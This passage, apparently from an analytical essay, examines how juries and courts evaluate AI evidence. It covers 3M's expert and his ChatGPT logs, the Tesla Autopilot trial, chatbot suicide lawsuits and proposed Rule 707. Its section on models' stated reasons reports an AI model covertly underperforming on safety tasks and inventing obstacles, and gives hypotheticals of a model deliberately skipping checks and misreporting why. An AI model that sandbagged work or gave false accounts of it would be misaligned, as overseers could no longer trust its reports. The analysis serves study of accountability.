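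In August 2026 the jury put 3M's share of the responsibility at 30% and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, as Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, announced. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. It would be easy to conclude that ChatGPT cost 3M the case, but other juries have heard claims about the same explosion:

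| Verdict | Finding about 3M | Award |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | partly responsible | $37.9 million |
| November 2025 | 49% responsible | $118 million |
| May 2026 | not responsible | none against 3M |
| August 2026, after the ChatGPT evidence | 30% responsible | $61.5 million |

The first award went to five victims and also concerned a second company (Jones, 2025, *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims*). The Texas Lawbook reported the 49% finding. In May 2026 the plaintiffs were business and property owners (Martínez, 2026, *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*), and the jury blamed only the factory's owner (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*).

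The August jury's 30% falls between the 49% and zero that two earlier juries reached on the same explosion. The prompts may have raised 3M's share by 20 points or had no effect, and the result would be equally plausible either way. The trials also had different plaintiffs, and probably different evidence and arguments. Measuring the effect of one piece of evidence would require many more trials than a single accident can produce.

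The lawyers' behaviour is better evidence of what people in the courtroom expected. 3M preferred to lose its expert, and the plaintiffs chose to call a witness their opponent had hired, so both sides evidently thought the logs would hurt 3M. The student experiment in which confidence in an expert fell after he disclosed using AI suggests they were right about the direction of the effect. But its participants heard only that the expert had used AI, while the Houston jury heard what 3M's expert had asked it for.

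Those logs were available because ChatGPT had saved the conversations and the lawyers thought to demand them. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot could not remember what he had typed. The judge did not find him credible, partly for that reason and partly because he could not explain which sources Copilot relies on or how it uses them. Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* advises experts to keep a record of their prompts and check the results independently. The judge in *Weber* decided the facts himself and could ask for the prompt, but jurors usually depend on a lawyer to ask, and the lawyer must first know that an AI was involved.

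## Trials as a check on how AI systems behave

In the Houston explosion litigation, an AI helped a witness write a report. Other lawsuits are disputes over the behavior of an AI system itself, such as a car that drove into two people or a chatbot that discussed suicide with a teenager. The jury has to decide what the system did and whether its maker should pay, so the public can also learn from a trial how the system behaves.

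Jurors can weigh a record of what an AI system did only if the system creates the record, the company keeps it and hands it over, the judge admits it, and the parties do not settle. The company has some control over most of these steps, and jurors usually learn nothing about the cases that never reach trial.

### The crash in Key Largo

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet at about 60 miles an hour. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died and he was badly injured. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who then took their case against Tesla to a federal jury in Miami.

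The best evidence of what Autopilot did was a package of video and sensor data. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the car sent this package to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs had access to the car's Autopilot computer, and a hacker who knew Tesla's systems recovered enough from it to show that the package had existed. Tesla then found a copy on its servers. The company denied hiding anything and said it had believed it did not have the data.

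Whichever account is right, the data reached the jury because Tesla's engineers had designed the car to save it, a copy had survived, and the plaintiffs could pay people who knew where to look. If any one of these conditions had not been met, jurors would have had to rely mostly on McGee's memory and on what investigators found at the scene.

At the trial in July 2025, both sides used the electronic record. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had detected what was ahead but had neither stopped the car nor warned McGee in time. Tesla stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed, and said that no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Both points could be true, like the two experts' accounts of the same risk score, but here each side could examine the data and answer the other. Jurors also heard McGee say that he had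 trusted the car too much, and heard public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about what Autopilot could do.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

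Neither number measures how well the software performs. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers of its limits, and the 33% compares Tesla's fault with McGee's. An engineer would learn more about how often Autopilot misses the end of a road from the sensor data than from the verdict.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence about the missing data and Musk's statements had prejudiced the jury. Jurors who believe that a company hid data may reasonably infer that the data was bad for the company, but these jurors had the data and could judge it for themselves. The dispute over its disappearance should therefore have affected only their view of Tesla's honesty, which may have mattered for the punitive damages. Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026.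 Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal. Appeals from Bloom's court go to the Eleventh Circuit, whose judges work from the written record and normally defer to a jury on the facts.

### Cases that settle

The plaintiffs' lawyers said that they had offered to settle for $60 million before the trial and that Tesla had refused. The company had some reason to be confident, because in 2023 two California juries had found for Tesla in lawsuits over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. But Tesla had also avoided some trials. In April 2024, just before the trial was due to begin, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier.

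Tesla settled more Autopilot cases in June and September 2026, so juries did not decide those either. The timing suggests that losing $243 million had made the company more cautious about juries. But Tesla had sometimes settled before that loss, as it did in the Huang case, and it may have had a weaker defense in the later cases.

A settlement can suit both sides of a lawsuit. The family gets money without waiting years or risking a loss, and the company avoids a public account of what its product did. People outside the lawsuit benefit much less, because the terms are usually confidential and documents the company handed over under a protective order, which limits who may see them, often stay out of public view.

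Settlements also distort the picture that verdicts give of a system. Suppose that 100 families sue a company, and its system was at fault in 50 of the cases. The company has the logs and knows which cases those are, so it settles 40 of them and only 10 of the others. Juries then hear 10 cases in which the system was at fault and 40 in which it was not. Even if every jury gets the facts right, the company wins 80% of its trials, and it can truthfully advertise this. Settlements can also make a system look worse than it is, for example if the company settles weak claims because fighting them would cost more. Anyone who counts verdicts to judge a product therefore needs to know how many claims settled and why.

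### Conversations as evidence

In lawsuits over chatbots, the evidence of how the system behaved is often a transcript. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. Their complaint includes long excerpts from his ChatGPT conversations, which they found after his death. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the excerpts were selective.

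Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over suicides and some over delusions or other psychological harm. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, also sued OpenAI. The estate says that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs about his mother and that OpenAI refused to hand over his complete conversations. None of these suits had reached a jury by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle similar suits with several families, so those cases ended without a jury.

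Courts can order a company to keep and disclose users' conversations with its chatbot. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the obligation ended that September. The judge later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers needed a large sample to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, while a family suing over a relative's death mostly needs that one person's conversations. In both kinds of lawsuit, much of the evidence belongs to people who did not choose to take part.

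A chatbot transcript lets jurors read the conduct in dispute instead of inferring it, though the transcript may be incomplete or, in principle, forged. This puts them in a much better position than they are in with a DNA program's ratio, where they have to ask whether the number accurately describes the DNA evidence.

It is harder to determine what the chatbot's words caused and whether the company should have prevented them. An expert can't observe what would have happened to a teenager without the chatbot, but she can test how the chatbot behaves. She could take the conversation up to the disputed message, have the same model answer it 1,000 times, and count how often it offers help and how often it gives harmful instructions. If the harmful reply appears in 400 of the 1,000 runs, the design has a serious problem. If it appears once, it looks more like a rare failure, though perhaps still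 one that the company should have caught. She could then repeat the test with the safeguard that the plaintiffs say was missing to see whether it reduces harmful replies.

To run such a test, the expert needs the transcript, the same version of the model, its hidden instructions, any stored memories of the user, and the settings that control how much its answers vary. Companies update these often, so a family that sues a year later may find that the public version behaves differently. If the company keeps only the conversation, the expert can't use this test to show jurors how likely the model's response was.

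### A proposed rule for machine evidence

Where both sides have experts, as in the Key Largo case, Rule 702 already lets the judge examine the methods behind their opinions. The rule is much less clear when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, describes this worry in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. He gives the example of facial recognition, where the witness may be someone who only pressed the button and has no idea how the system works.

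Committees had studied the problem for about two years when they published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. An essay in the *Texas Law Review*, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, prints that draft alongside the committee's revision of May 2026:

| | Draft of August 2025 | Revision of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
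| When it applies | if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same evidence | the same |
| What the party must show | the four requirements of Rule 702 | the same four, written out in full |
| Whether an expert must explain the system to the judge | not stated | ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | not in the text | reasonable notice required |
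| Exemption | "simple scientific instruments" | facts that a court can accept without proof |

Google Maps distances are an example of the last exemption. The revision defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

Without such a rule, a party usually has to satisfy only the rules on authenticity, which set a lower standard. For machines, one of these rules calls for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". The *Texas Law Review* essay found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authenticating evidence this way, and in only two had the party offering the evidence relied on that rule. This shows that the existing accuracy test gets little use, but not that the problem is rare, since judges may have allowed plenty of machine evidence without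 writing about it.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included a case about an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in the papers for its May 2026 meeting. A woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail posted an AirTag to her brother as a trial, and it arrived. She then posted one to her own address and tracked it to the defendant's home. He argued that she couldn't explain how the device worked, but the appeals court held that her testimony was enough to meet the low standard for authenticity. The reporter, a law professor who drafts for the committee, calls this exactly the kind of case that can happen without the stricter standard.

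The AirTag case is a weak example for the revised rule. The woman had tested the device under nearly the same conditions, which is more than many parties do for expensive software. An AirTag also mostly reports its location, so it might not count as artificial intelligence under the new definition. In another case from the same papers, which fits the worry better, a man sued over his arrest and imprisonment after a mistaken facial recognition match. He said the match came from a database made up largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The officers had no training in the software.

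### Objections to the rule and Roth's reply

Of the 59 public comments on the August 2025 draft that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The Department of Justice, which has a seat on the committee, had cast the only vote against publishing the draft. In a 13-page letter, it argued that the existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new one would create problems where few exist, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). At the May meeting, its representative said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one.

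Other critics feared that the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, praised the goal but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony". Parties may read a rule that lists the conditions for admitting machine evidence without an expert as encouragement not to call one. Many critics also found "machine-generated" too broad, since it could cover an email or a fax.

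Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the committee, rejected the idea that the rule would allow something new. "The status quo already allows this," she wrote. At the May meeting she gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to extract data from phones. Under current rules, a judge could let an ordinary witness report the tool's analysis of a suspect's key contacts without applying Rule 702.

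Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases. She distinguished a copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool's inferences about the relationships in those contents, which serve the same function as expert analysis. This distinction is workable in many cases and answers part of the complaint about breadth.

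Roth has the stronger argument about whether software output can be admitted without an expert. The Department of Justice is right that a judge can already require one, but no rule says the judge must, and a party with weak software will prefer a judge who doesn't. Defenders of the proposed rule say parties are taking advantage of this and the department says they aren't, but neither side has published a count. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

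In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly work for expert testimony and forgeries. To fill this gap, he looks to hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside the courtroom.

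### From the May meeting to the October conference

On 7 May 2026 the committee chose not to send the rule forward. Its members preferred the revised version, but the changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, and they wanted technical experts and trial lawyers to examine the draft first. According to the *Texas Law Review* essay, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

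Together with this topic, the committee discussed a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that a recording is an AI fake would have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. A bare accusation would not be enough. Tesla's lawyers came close to making a bare accusation in the Huang case in 2023, when they suggested that a recorded statement by Musk about his cars' abilities might be a deepfake. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

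The committee questioned whether courts needed this rule yet. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. The committee's reporter warned that even technology companies cannot reliably detect AI fakes, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported similar warnings from OpenAI and Meta.

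The conference was part of the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, which the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) had announced in June. It was to have one panel of AI experts and another of civil and criminal trial lawyers. The conference apparently brought the rule no closer to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the effort is stuck over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. Bellin's abstract already treats the federal proposal as a failure, though the committee had kept a revised draft under consideration after the comment period.

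### Evidence that nobody can cross-examine

Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule will mostly govern what jurors may hear, not how they can test it. Under the revised text, an expert would ordinarily have to explain the system to the judge before trial, but a party could still present the output to the jury without the expert. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial as well, but members preferred the version without that requirement.

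The official note on the draft acknowledges this concern and suggests that the opponent could challenge the output with reports, data, their own expert, or examples of the system contradicting itself. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), urged the October conference to discuss whether anyone can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence without an expert to question. LCJ represents large corporations and the law firms that defend them, so the concern isn't limited to criminal defence lawyers. The experiments on cross-examination suggest that lawyers need specific flaws to point to, and they have few chances to find any at trial when no witness presents a machine's output.

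The note also recommends a jury instruction. In the November 2025 draft, the judge would tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The May 2026 version keeps only the warning against assuming that it is reliable. The earlier wording was better because experiments have not established that jurors generally trust machines too much, and people in some of them rejected accurate machine judgements. A one-sided warning could make such people discount good evidence even more.

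For disputes about an AI's own conduct, the note's list of things for judges to consider may be more useful than the rule. The list includes what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system. A judge who asked a chatbot company about these things early in a lawsuit could find out whether an expert will be able to rerun the conversation.

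### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Unlike other machines, an AI system will produce an answer in good English when people ask it why it did something. Lawyers will be tempted to put such answers in front of juries, and so will companies whose systems produce good explanations.

A human witness swears to tell the truth, can go to prison for lying, remembers some of what she saw, and answers a lawyer's follow-up questions while jurors watch. None of this applies to a model. It faces no punishment, and a new conversation usually starts without memory of the old one, so its account of an earlier decision is a new guess based on what the questioner supplies. The hearsay rules offer little help because they apply to statements by people. Furman's report adds that the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which an AI process cannot undergo.

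A lawyer could type questions into the model. A judge did something like this in *Matter of Weber*, the New York case about an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot. According to the committee's papers, the court repeatedly asked Copilot its own question and got a different figure each time. When the court asked whether Copilot's calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them.

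The changing figures are direct evidence about the system because they show how it behaves when someone repeats a calculation. The reply about verification is much weaker evidence, because a model would probably generate the same sensible sentence whether its calculations were good or bad. A reply that its figures were fully reliable would also have been no reason to trust them more.

A reasoning trace is better evidence than an explanation requested a year later, because it comes from the same run as the conduct. But a trace can still be wrong about causes, and the experiments on AI explanations suggest that readers are poor at noticing. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model had invented obstacles to explain poor work.

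Likelihood ratios show why a lawyer should look beyond a model's own excuse for failing a task. Suppose a company's model fails to finish a safety check and reports that a file was missing. In this invented example, a model would report this 95% of the time if the file really was missing, and 60% of the time if it had simply done poor work. The report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of a missing file, which makes it very weak evidence. The computer's file system also keeps a log that the model cannot alter. If the log shows a missing file 99% of the time when the file is missing and 1% of the time when it is not, a log entry showing the file missing has a ratio of 99.

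Reasons in a model's trace that count against it deserve more weight than reasons that excuse it. Suppose that 20% of the traces from runs in which a model deliberately skips a check include a sentence saying so, and that 1% of traces from innocent runs contain a similar sentence by accident. Finding the sentence multiplies the odds of a deliberate choice by 20. Not finding it multiplies them by 80/99, or about 0.8, so its absence is only weak evidence of innocence. Similarly, people's diaries are more often used to convict them than to clear them. The absence of such a sentence is even weaker evidence if the company trained the model in ways that keep these sentences out of its traces.

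The company usually holds the model's traces, and several companies show users only a summary. A plaintiff who wants the original trace has to demand it, and a careful one would ask for every run on similar tasks, not just the one the company picked. With 500 traces, an expert can check how often the stated reason was present when the model misbehaved and how often it was present when the model didn't. Those rates give the jury a way to weigh the explanation.

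### Juries compared with other checks

Unlike researchers and journalists, a court can make a company hand over documents, answer questions under oath and let the other side's experts into its systems. In the Key Largo case, Tesla's data came to light because the lawsuit gave the plaintiffs a reason to look for it and a judge who could require answers. Each side also hired people to find faults in the other's account. Trials are open to the public, so other families, regulators and rival engineers can learn from the testimony. Damages on the scale of $243 million also give a company's managers a reason to take the testimony seriously.

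Juries also hear from people who never dealt with the company. Tesla's agreements with buyers have generally sent disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the car, so no such agreement bound them. Someone who harms only himself with a product may have signed away his right to a jury trial.

Trials are a slow check on how AI systems behave. In the Tesla case, the crash happened in April 2019, the jury decided in August 2025, and the judge resolved the objections in February 2026. In those nearly seven years, Tesla changed its software many times. The gap would be worse for chatbots, because a company can replace a model several times while one lawsuit waits for trial. A verdict on a retired model can still compensate a family, but it is poor evidence of how the current one behaves.

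Trials also examine only some of the harm that AI systems cause, because some cases settle and because somebody has to suffer enough harm to make a lawsuit worthwhile. An AI that gives slightly bad advice to ten million people may do more damage than one that contributes to a single death, yet few lawyers would take the case of any one of the ten million. Harm that the victim never notices, such as harm from a biased recommendation, may never reach a lawyer.

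Jurors are also open to persuasion. Because they see one incident in detail and know that somebody died, they can easily believe that the danger was obvious beforehand. Experts can choose true statements that favour their client, and a company can usually afford more experts than a family can. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo trial had experienced lawyers, several experts and a good record, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than they will be in many other trials.

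Regulators avoid some of these problems. The US road safety agency opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 and reviewed nearly 1,000 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention, though it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The recall came 20 months before the Miami verdict and affected far more drivers. The agency could look for a pattern across crashes, which a jury with one crash cannot do. But it had let Autopilot stay on the road for years, and months after the recall it began asking whether the changes were enough. The agency and the jury reached related conclusions in different ways, and a company that persuades one may not persuade the other.

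No comparable agency in the United States investigates deaths linked to chatbots the way crash investigators examine cars, so the courts have to do more of that work, and they depend more heavily on what the company has saved. A law requiring companies to keep the conversation, the model version and its instructions for a few years would help both plaintiffs and innocent companies. It would raise the same privacy objections that OpenAI made to the order in the copyright case. Lawmakers could partly address those objections by requiring companies to keep only the conversations that their own systems had flagged as dangerous, but this would give companies a reason to flag fewer.
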